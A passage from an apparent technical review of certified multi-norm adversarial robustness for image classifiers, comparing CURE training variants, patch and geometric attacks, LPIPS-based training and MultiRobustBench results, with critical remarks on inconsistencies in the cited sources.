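| CURE-Joint | 34.9% | 35.0% | 41.4% | 28.2% |
| CURE-Max | 32.0% | 33.7% | 39.0% | 23.3% |
| CURE-Random | 34.1% | 35.1% | 40.9% | 26.2% |
| CURE-Scratch | 32.9% | 34.2% | 39.6% | 24.9% |

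All four CURE networks beat the L-infinity network on average, by 3.9 to 6.8 points. The gain doesn't track union accuracy, however. CURE-Joint has the best average here but a lower union accuracy than CURE-Scratch. (The table's caption credits CURE-Scratch with the best average, contrary to its own figures.)

The contrast and brightness changes are also a weaker test than they appear. With pixel values from 0 to 1, they change each value by at most about 0.011, well within the L-infinity budget of 0.031. Only rotation, scaling and shear take the image outside the norm balls.

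The choice of verifier complicates the comparison further, because FGV does much worse on networks that weren't trained for interval proofs. CURE trains networks to have tight interval bounds, so its higher figures may partly reflect easier proofs. FGV's weakness may also explain the zeros in the L2 row. A CIFAR-10 network trained specifically for interval proofs of rotation reaches about 63% over ±10 degrees, compared with 35% for the best CURE network. Jiang and colleagues also report that a geometrically robust network lacked multi-norm robustness, so transfer failed in the reverse direction too.

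Results are more erratic for patch attacks, in which the attacker may replace any square of 2 by 2 pixels. On MNIST, certified accuracy rose from 68.9% with L-infinity training to 77.4% with CURE-Scratch. On CIFAR-10, both single-norm networks scored 0.0%, CURE-Joint 0.2%, CURE-Scratch 10.1% and CURE-Random 16.0%. A patch of four pixels changes at most 12 colour values by at most 1 each, so a guarantee at the usual L1 budget of 12 would cover every such patch. But Jiang and colleagues used L1 budgets of 1 or less on CIFAR-10.

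Training against a single norm can leave a classifier with little robustness to a wider range of attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues tested classifiers on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using five attacks: L-infinity, L2, small spatial distortions, recolouring and JPEG compression artefacts. They counted an image as robust only if the classifier labelled it correctly under all five. Accuracy was 0.5% after L-infinity training, 12.3% after L2 training and 32.5% after training against LPIPS-bounded changes. The LPIPS-trained classifier had not trained on any of the five attacks. But an attack within an LPIPS budget reduced the accuracy of the most robust classifier in the study to 2.4%.

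*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes MultiRobustBench (Dai et al., 2023) as a benchmark that tests 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Under the worst attack, the models do worse than random guessing, even where their average across attacks has improved. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because an attacker who can exploit a network's weaknesses can push its accuracy to zero, and a large enough change to the input defeats any classifier.

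Talluri also reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 models. A table in the same preprint seems to credit a gap of more than 23 points to Dai and colleagues, so the two figures may not be independent. The CURE results show the gap between average and worst-case robustness more clearly. The L2-only network has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 when averaged over the three norms, at 44.1% compared with 31.9% for CURE-Finetune, but its union accuracy is zero.
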